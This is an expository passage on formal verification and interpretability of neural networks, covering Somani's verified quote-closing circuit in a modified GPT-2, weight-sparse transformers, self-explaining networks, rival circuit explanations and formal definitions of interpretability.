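Another way to verify larger models is to change the network until a checker can handle it, whereas faster verifiers and statistical certificates leave the network unchanged. Ladner and Althoff did this on a small scale when they retrained a sparse autoencoder to get a tighter bound. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed a language model the size of GPT-2 small, then proved four properties of a circuit that closes quotation marks.

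### Replacing the parts that solvers handle badly

Solvers work best with weighted sums and with functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. A standard transformer contains several operations of other kinds, and Somani replaced or removed them:

- *Softmax* turns an attention head's scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The replacement, *sparsemax*, subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the weights add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.
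- *Layer normalization* divides a vector by its own standard deviation, which involves a square root and division by a number that depends on the input. Somani trained the model for 5,000 more steps while replacing this standard deviation with a constant in all 25 places. The operation is then linear and can be merged into the next layer.
- *GELU*, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, is a smooth curve. Its replacement, *LeakyReLU*, has two straight pieces: it leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant.

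Somani had first tried a substitute for layer normalization that was also made of straight pieces, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. In one small test model, it also caused the checker to return "unknown" for half of the inputs, because tiny changes could move those inputs from one piece to another.

Sparsemax leaves another obstacle in attention, because a head computes each score by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, and both depend on the input. Somani dealt with these products only in the circuit to be verified, by replacing attention heads with short programs.

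The table shows how much worse the changed network predicts text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Perplexity is the loss on a different scale. A perplexity of 23 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely ones.

| Version of the model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 3.134 | 23.0 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.197 | 24.5 |
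| Layer normalization also removed | 3.206 | 24.7 |
| Two heads also replaced by programs | 3.241 | 25.6 |

Perplexity rose by about 11 per cent in total. The extra 5,000 training steps may hide part of the loss in performance, and Somani did not test the final model on a broad set of other tasks.

### Four properties of a circuit

The quote-closing task asks whether the next token should be a single or a double quotation mark. Let D be a finite list of prompts, C the circuit with everything outside it set to zero, and d(C, x) whichever of the two marks gets the higher logit on prompt x. A reference program P gives the correct answer, which is the mark that matches the opening one. The four properties are:

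1. *Agreement*: for every x in D, d(C, x) = P(x).
2. *Invariance*: if x and x′ in D differ only in ways that should not matter, then d(C, x) = d(C, x′).
3. *Edge necessity*: for every edge e in C, there is an x in D for which d(C, x) ≠ d(C∖e, x).
4. *Robustness*: for every x in D, the decision stays the same if each number in the final residual stream changes by up to ε.

Robustness is the only property that covers infinitely many cases, and removing layer normalization makes it easy to check. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the final residual stream, plus a constant. If u and w are the weights for the right and wrong marks, the decision is safe exactly when

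lead of the right mark > ε × Σ_i |u_i − w_i|

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers, the differences between the weights were 2, −1 and 1, and the right mark led by 0.1. The absolute values of the differences would sum to 4, so the decision would be safe for any ε below 0.1/4 = 0.025.

Somani first verified all four properties in a model with about 8,000 parameters, on the quotes task and a similar one with square and curly brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs.

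### Circuits found in the trained model

Somani first looked for existing circuits in the larger model. In each round, Somani chose a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it once on fresh ones, then used all the prompts so far to choose a circuit in the next round.

| Round | Prompts used to choose | Quote circuit, correct on fresh prompts | Bracket circuit, correct on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
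| 1 | 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 2 | 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| 3 | 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

The quote circuit had 17 edges and missed one prompt out of 256. That score would be excellent for an experimental account, but the one failure is a counterexample to a claim about every prompt. The bracket circuit had no failures in the third round, but only because it had grown to 340 edges and included all 144 attention heads, so it no longer singled out a mechanism.

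Both tasks require the model to find the opening mark and copy its type, so neither algorithm is more complicated than the other. The difference in circuit size probably comes from how training spread the two behaviours across the network.

### A program in place of an attention head

Somani then set out to build a circuit that was correct on all 1,280 prompts from the third round, instead of looking for one that would pass on fresh prompts. These 1,280 prompts, half with single quotes and half with double quotes, were the new domain.

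The quote circuit contained two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0 (numbered by layer, then head). For each head, Somani searched for a short program that selects which tokens to attend to using only their identities and positions, without queries or keys. The head still uses learned matrices to read from the selected tokens and write the result to the residual stream, but this step is linear for a given prompt.

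Retraining the whole model around the programs did not work. Two attempts failed to reach full agreement. A third reached it, but the model did not depend on the programs, since removing both changed none of its decisions about quotes.

A test of the model before this retraining showed why. With heads 7.11 and 9.0 set to zero, it still closed 1,256 of the 1,280 quotations correctly, so it already had another way to get the answer. Retraining only extended this method to the other 24 prompts.

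Somani therefore froze every parameter outside the program heads and trained only the heads' reading and writing matrices. Setting these heads to zero also removes everything the training changed, so the training cannot create a new path that bypasses them. After this training, the full model and the circuit alone both answered all 1,280 prompts correctly.

A final search dropped head 9.0, leaving a circuit with three edges:

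word vectors → MLP in the first layer → program head 7.11 → logits

The checker handles one prompt at a time. The prompt fixes the program's choice of tokens, and exact arithmetic with fractions determines which piece of each LeakyReLU applies, so the circuit reduces to two exact logits. Checking all four properties on all 1,280 prompts took 66.61 seconds. An earlier encoding, which kept the intermediate steps as unknowns for a solver, took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt.

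The robustness proof used ε = 0.01, and the smallest safe radius for any prompt was about 0.015.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced far more heads under a looser standard. They had a language model write Python programs that imitate attention patterns, and ranked the programs by how well they predicted the patterns on new text. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, and the median overlap between predicted and actual patterns was up to 70 per cent. In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16 per cent. Somani accepted a program only if the circuit made the right decision on every prompt, but did this for only two heads and one task.

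### How much the four proofs establish

The four properties are less demanding than they may sound. Somani notes that running the circuit on each of the 1,280 prompts is enough to check agreement. Invariance then follows whenever the reference program gives the same answer to both prompts. Edge necessity is almost automatic in a chain, because cutting any link stops information about the opening mark from reaching the logits. With a link cut, the circuit gives the same answer to every prompt and is wrong on half of them, which matches the 640 failures the checker found for each edge. Robustness extends beyond the list of prompts, but it covers changes only at the last step, after the circuit has run.

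The proofs also apply only to the circuit in the altered model. Somani does not claim that the original heads followed the programs, or that the original model contained a three-edge circuit. In the complete altered model, the older route still runs alongside the program heads. The circuit is a correct way to close these quotations, but removing both program heads leaves 1,256 correct decisions, as before, so they determine the outcome on only 24 of the 1,280 prompts. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion was meant to expose this kind of redundancy.

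The proofs do not compare the two quotation marks with the rest of the vocabulary, so another token could have a higher logit than either. They also do not extend to prompts outside the list, where a solver found a synthetic counterexample of at most three tokens. Somani has not yet built a verified bracket circuit at this scale.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another option is to make the whole model simpler from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

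Researchers at OpenAI wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the network at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. Somani's circuit has the same general structure, with an early MLP followed by one later head.

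A circuit for counting nested brackets led to a testable prediction. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model continue as if the list were not nested. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the idea from circuits to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

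The trade-off is much worse than in Somani's experiment. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones.

They also offer no proof, and they acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) shows why this matters. Drori reproduced the main result on two of three new tasks, then applied the same kind of search to a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate, although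 the model had no reason to have learned this task. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the original model was right 81 per cent of the time.

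Drori set the deleted parts to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages did, but may have made the circuits less faithful. The results are evidence against the search method, but they don't settle whether sparse models are easier to understand. They also show that explanations of a sparse network still need a strict test.

### Networks that output their own sufficient sets

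A network can also learn to produce an explanation along with each prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, added a second output that gives every input feature a score from 0 to 1. The features that score at least 0.5 form a set S, which is meant to be sufficient for the prediction. Training minimizes

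prediction error + λ × faithfulness error + ξ × sum of the scores

To calculate the faithfulness error, the program runs the network a second time with the features in S held fixed and the others changed. In the main version, the changes come from an attack designed to make the prediction fail, and they stay within a radius of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term keeps S small.

| Images | Size of S | Sets that withstood the attack | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
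|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% of pixels | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |

An explanation takes a fraction of a millisecond, because the network produces it together with the prediction. Most of the extra computation happens during training, which took about four to seven times as long as usual. The ImageNet network is a ResNet-50, which is too large for the verifiers that prove such sets.

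The guarantee is correspondingly weaker, because an attack that fails in ten steps does not prove that no counterexample exists. On ImageNet, nearly one set in five failed even this test. In the same study, sets from Anchors withstood the attack for 97.5 per cent of digits, whereas 25 per cent passed a verifier's check in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. The two studies used different networks, but the gap suggests that attacks can miss many counterexamples.

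The result also depends on how the other features change. When Bassan and colleagues replaced the other pixels of the digits with black, only 11.8 per cent of the sets remained sufficient. Small sets can also be misleading, because training against attacks makes a network less sensitive to small changes. S may then be small because few pixels can alter the prediction within the radius.

On small enough networks, a verifier could check these sets afterwards, as one did with the decision patterns that Gopinath and colleagues learned from data.

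### Whether this explains the right model

Someone who wants to know how an existing model works may object that these methods explain a different model. Somani's proof does not establish how the original model closes quotations, and a sparse model trained from scratch may have learned a different algorithm than an ordinary model would.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to output a single mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These experiments suggest that the two models represent the type of quotation mark in related ways, but not that they share a whole circuit.

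Somani replies in *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* that language models are engineered products, so their designers can change them. The essay compares a model to a web browser. Nobody can prove that a browser will never crash, but programmers can prove that particular routines use memory safely, and they can rewrite a routine to make such a proof possible. On this view, engineers could replace standard attention with something easier to verify.

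The reply works if people use the altered model instead of the original, because the proof then applies to the model in use. An 11 per cent rise in perplexity might be acceptable for a model with a narrow, safety-critical job, but using 100 times as much computation rarely would be. The reply does not help an auditor who has to assess a model that someone else has already trained and released.

Somani also tested an approach that leaves the circuit unchanged. It trains a small ReLU network to copy the circuit's behaviour, then uses a solver to check whether a proposed program always agrees with the copy. For one of the sparse circuits that track quotation marks, the program had matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program output a double mark while the circuit and its copy output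 a single one. For a bracket-counting circuit, the solver proved that the program and the copy agreed on every input in the domain. This proof applies to the original circuit only if the copy also matches that circuit on every input in the domain.

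## What a proved property leaves unexplained

A solver can prove that a short program and a neural network agree on every input in a domain. Whether the proof explains the network depends on what an explanation has to contain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of a metal rod that gets longer as it heats up. One explanation is the law that all metals expand with heat. Another is that heat makes the atoms vibrate harder, which increases the average distance between them. The law implies that the rod had to expand, but only the second explanation describes how it did.

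A verified invariant explains a prediction as a general law would. The small two-input network predicts class 1 for (1, −1) because that input turns neuron a on and neuron b off, and the network predicts class 1 for every such input. The invariant rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show how the network gets from the input to the output. For this network, the proof does show how, because it follows the numbers through each layer. For larger networks, a proof may consist of thousands of bounds and cases that nobody reads.

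### The network as its own explanation

If an explanation only had to be faithful, the best explanation of a network would be the network itself, since its weights determine every output and intermediate value exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see a paradox in researchers having this complete description and still not understanding the network.

An explanation can be proved faithful and still be too large to understand. All the input features together always fix the prediction, and the complete network is always a faithful circuit of itself. Researchers therefore also require explanations to be small. An explanation that uses 8 pixels is no more faithful than one that uses all 784, but a person can take it in.

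A rule can also be short without explaining much. In the two-input network, the rule "if c is on, the network predicts class 1" is shorter than the two-neuron rule, but it does little more than restate the prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. They regard explanations as compressions that help someone understand, so the best explanation depends on which concepts that person already has and what they want to do with it.

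An explanation can be "small" in several senses. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. "All 1,024 neurons are on" mentions more neurons than a list of 30 arbitrary ones, but its description is much shorter. Proof length is another measure, and a computer can calculate it without human judgment. But Gross and colleagues concede that their compact proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

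### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

If a property mentions only a network's inputs and outputs, it holds for every network that computes the same function. For example, ReluSplitter rewrites a network without changing the function it computes, so a robustness property of the original also holds for the rewritten version and cannot explain what differs between them.

A proof about a circuit refers to the network's components, but several circuits in the same network may satisfy the proved property. In Hadad and colleagues' XOR network, for example, one faithful circuit copies x2 and another combines two different components.

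In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such rivals in trained networks. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to try every circuit.

They first ran each circuit alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron often allows more than one reading. For example, a neuron might output 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. It computes OR if any value above 0.5 counts as "true", and AND if only values above 1.5 do. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

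Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each way of matching an algorithm to the neurons with the interchange interventions of causal abstraction. They found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

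A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Each can be joined to the unchanged earlier layers to form a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one idle connection, and so do two placements of the same algorithm. The tests were also lenient, since a circuit only had to compute XOR correctly. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which requires a circuit and the model to react alike to damage, would probably reject many of these circuits. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest a stricter form of causal abstraction, in which an explanation has to account for every activation and justify whatever it leaves out. They accept that large language models may behave differently,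 but think someone would have to show why the problem should disappear with size.

They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Any explanation that works may satisfy someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs.

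### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give names to these two aims. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps match too. It is explanatorily faithful over a distribution of inputs to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer are close to the network's actual activations there.

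One description of a network can predict its outputs better than another does but its internal states worse, as the simpler description of the neurons did for the 2-SAT transformer.

Proofs can address either kind of faithfulness. A verifier can check claims about intermediate activations as well as outputs, and the δ-equivalence of a transcoder is a claim about the activations at one layer. The objection about rival mechanisms therefore applies to what people choose to prove, not to proof itself.

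Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that a trained network contains one idealized explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to recover. If an account predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, they think it is probably close to the ideal one, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Philosophers make the same argument for believing that successful scientific theories are approximately true.

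The XOR experiments weaken this argument because two different algorithms passed an intervention test perfectly in the same network, without any unlikely coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that this test reduced a few neurons to "true" or "false", and that far fewer rival explanations would closely match the network at every layer. But the closer the match has to be, the more the explanation resembles a copy of the network.

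Interventions on large models can be ambiguous in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses descriptions of Claude as believing that it is being tested. The frequency of these descriptions changed as expected when Anthropic researchers made the prompts more realistic or steered the model's activations. A state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looks would have produced the same changes.

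### True but beside the point

People ask for explanations in ordinary language, so someone has to translate each question into a domain and a property. No verifier can check the translation, because the original question has no formal version to compare it with. For example, "Does the network recognize stop signs?" might become "Does the label stay the same if each pixel of this photograph changes by at most one brightness level?" Proving that the label stays the same answers very little of the original question.

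*Evaluating Explanations* draws on a related distinction from the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who held that a scientific explanation must include a general law. A statement can be true of every member of a group without being a law. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, but "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" could be true only by coincidence, so it gives no reason to expect the next member to be bald.

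Somani's proof of agreement for the quote-closing circuit covers 1,280 listed prompts, and a solver found a counterexample outside the list. A proof over a continuous region is better in this respect because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. However, the edge of the region may only reflect how far the verifier was able to check.

How precise an explanation must be is another informal choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can only ever interpret a network to a given level of precision, and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision. A loose account may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model roughly, but not for someone who has to guarantee its performance.

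Finally, a proof may cover only a single model, while people mostly use AI systems, which may sample from a model's outputs, call other software or run several models together. A theorem about the scores that one model assigns to the next token can leave open what the whole system will do.

All these objections apply at least as strongly to informal explanations, which often have no stated domain. With a proof, a critic can look up the domain and property and object to them.

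### What robustness proofs depend on

In ordinary software, a proof often teaches the reader something about the program, as the loop invariant for division does. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) tried to get similar insight from proofs that no small change to a given image alters how a network classifies it.

Their program, ProFIt, works with the last hidden layer. For each neuron there, the verifier has computed a lowest value l and a highest value u over the whole region of inputs. Banerjee and colleagues call this range a *proof feature*. ProFIt looks for a small set of proof features that is still enough for a proof when the other neurons contribute nothing. It ranks the neurons by

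priority = |w| × max(|l|, |u|)

where w is the neuron's weight in the correct class's lead over a rival. Suppose the lead is 3p − q + 0.2r, with p between 1 and 2, and q and r between 0 and 1. The lowest possible lead is 3 − 1 + 0 = 2, so the property holds. The priorities are 6 for p, 1 for q and 0.2 for r. With p alone the lowest lead is 3, so p is sufficient.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. Removing q made the property easier to prove because q counted against the correct class. The proof applies to a reduced network without the other neurons, so "sufficient" has a different meaning here than it does for a set of input features.

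To see what a proof feature depends on, Banerjee and colleagues calculated how the midpoint of its range shifts as each pixel gets more room to vary, and displayed the results as a heatmap. They compared networks trained in four ways, attempting 500 proofs for each network. The sizes are averages over the proofs that succeeded:

| Training | Digits: features kept | CIFAR-10: features kept | Heatmap of the top feature |
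|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.0 of 100 | 11.1 of 100 | object and background |
| On images altered by an attack | 6.0 of 1,000 | 9.7 of 100 | less background |
| For easy verification | 6.2 of 100 | 5.3 of 256 | little background, but parts of the object missing |
| Attack and verification combined | 3.5 of 100 | 9.0 of 250 | mostly the object |

Two networks can satisfy the same property for reasons that look very different to a person. The result does not seem to depend on the verifier, since different verifiers produced the same top feature in more than 95 per cent of cases. For the digits, the standard network had the shortest proofs even though those proofs relied on the background, so a short proof is not necessarily sensible.

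The last column is weaker evidence than the other two. It rests on the researchers' reading of heatmaps for representative images, so they explained proofs with a method that carries no guarantee. They also treated the background as spurious, but the background can matter, as it did for the handwritten 1 that VeriX explained.

Experiments with people are needed to find out whether readable proofs would help anyone, and even simpler explanations do not obviously help. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) reports no effect of explanations on how well people understood a system that recommends restaurants to groups. One possible reason is that participants were satisfied with the ratings they could already see and ignored the rest. The study did not test formal explanations. A comparable test of a verified rule would give people the rule and ask them to predict the network's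 outputs on new inputs.

### Predicting the network's outputs

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretability as this kind of prediction. In its introductory example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for a thermostat with an eight-position wheel and a display whose numbers mean nothing to him. At position 6, the display shows 1 and the room is too hot. At position 4, it shows 2 and the room is comfortable. Donald learns to read position 6 as "high heat" and position 4 as "medium heat", and can then predict the result without understanding the electronics.

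The formal name for this is *inference equivariance*. Let m be the network, h the user's own way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the network's terms into the user's. The network is interpretable to that user if

for every input x: τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

For every input, running the network and translating its answer must give the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. The requirement to cover every input comes from the standard of proof, and h represents the user.

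The definition also allows for partial success. Someone who believes the small two-input network predicts class 1 whenever x1 is greater than x2 is wrong at (4, 3), but right throughout the region of the two-neuron rule. The network is interpretable to this person in that region but not over the whole plane.

Most networks have too many possible inputs to check the equation on each one. With n yes-or-no inputs, there are 2ⁿ cases. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

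*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about when a shorter check is possible. The network's answer must depend on the input only through a list of *concepts*, such as "red" or "round", that is shorter than the list of inputs and keeps the information relevant to the task. The translation from the network's concepts to the user's must also be *sound*, meaning that anything that counts as red for the network counts as red for the user. With K yes-or-no concepts, there are 2ᴷ cases to check instead of 2ⁿ. That number still grows exponentially with the number of concepts, from 1,024 cases for ten concepts to about a trillion for forty.

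One check covers all images with the same concepts, but another network usually has to extract those concepts from the pixels, so the theorem also shifts part of the problem to that network. If that network labels a green apple as red, the user may reason correctly from a false premise.

Correct predictions do not even guarantee that the concepts have the right names. Suppose a network that classifies numbers as even or odd has two internal concepts with the Latin labels *nulla* (none) and *unum* (one). It activates *unum* for a picture of a 0, and the translation turns *unum* into "zero". The user correctly predicts "even" every time, although *unum* means "one". Barbiero and colleagues say that ruling out such mislabeling requires additional information about what the concepts should mean.

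A verifier may be able to check the equation without a table of all cases. If someone writes h and τ as programs, it can try to prove that the two sides agree, as Somani's solver did for a bracket-counting program and the copy of a circuit. This is still hard in the worst case, but a large number of inputs no longer rules it out. The proof would be about the program h, and whether a real person reasons like h would remain a question for psychology.

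In principle, every function meets the definition for some user. If h is the network itself and nothing needs translating, the two sides are always equal, which is the triviality problem again. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, accordingly call the ability to predict outputs essential but not enough. They add three conditions:

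- The model keeps the information that matters for the task and discards the rest.
- Its concepts mean the same to the model and to the user.
- Its structure is one that the user can reason about.

The last condition limits h. For example, a student who can only reason with weighted sums cannot represent XOR. A researcher who also knows the function max(0, z) can write XOR as x1 + x2 − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). A model that computes XOR is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

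According to the paper, feature attributions, sparse autoencoders, and decision trees that work on single pixels each fail at least one of these conditions. Some critics hold that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability is possible, because interpretability depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that their definition includes the user. They hypothesize that four conditions are enough, but experiments with people would be needed to show that models that meet them are easier to understand.

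### What interpretability is for

A proof's value as an explanation also depends on what someone wants from interpretability. A loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs a legible account, and a list of 300 inequalities doesn't help, however rigorous it is. But legibility becomes dangerous when people also take it as a sign of accuracy.

Others want scientific understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability to a natural science that studies artificial objects, and its main question is why networks generalize to new data the way they do. A theorem about one network in one small region contributes little to that unless it points to a principle that other networks share.

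Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, argues for a pragmatic approach in which researchers work on real models and judge progress by empirical feedback, even if their understanding is partial. *Evaluating Explanations* mentions tests of this kind, such as whether a sparse autoencoder's features help to remove knowledge from a model or to build a more robust classifier. These tests expose useless methods quickly, but they are worse at detecting a method that works for the wrong reason and will fail when conditions change.

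That risk is the main reason for the ambitious approach of Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers. Gao defends a long-term effort to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, arguing that deeper understanding is more likely to carry over to new models. The effort can succeed only if people can understand what networks have learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption *explanatory optimism* and leave it as a conjecture, since a network might rely on "alien concepts" that no explanation could make clear to a person.

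Somani wants interpretability to work like debugging. Engineers would trace a failure to a mechanism, change it, and prove that within a bounded domain the failure is gone and nothing else has changed. This does not require a unique explanation or a guarantee about every possible input. If there is another route to the failure, Somani expects a solver to reveal it by producing a counterexample.

A solver can reveal an alternative route only if someone has written a property that the route would violate. The four proofs about the quote-closing circuit did not reveal the older route in the same model, because they concerned only the circuit. Somani found that route by switching off two attention heads in an ordinary experiment.
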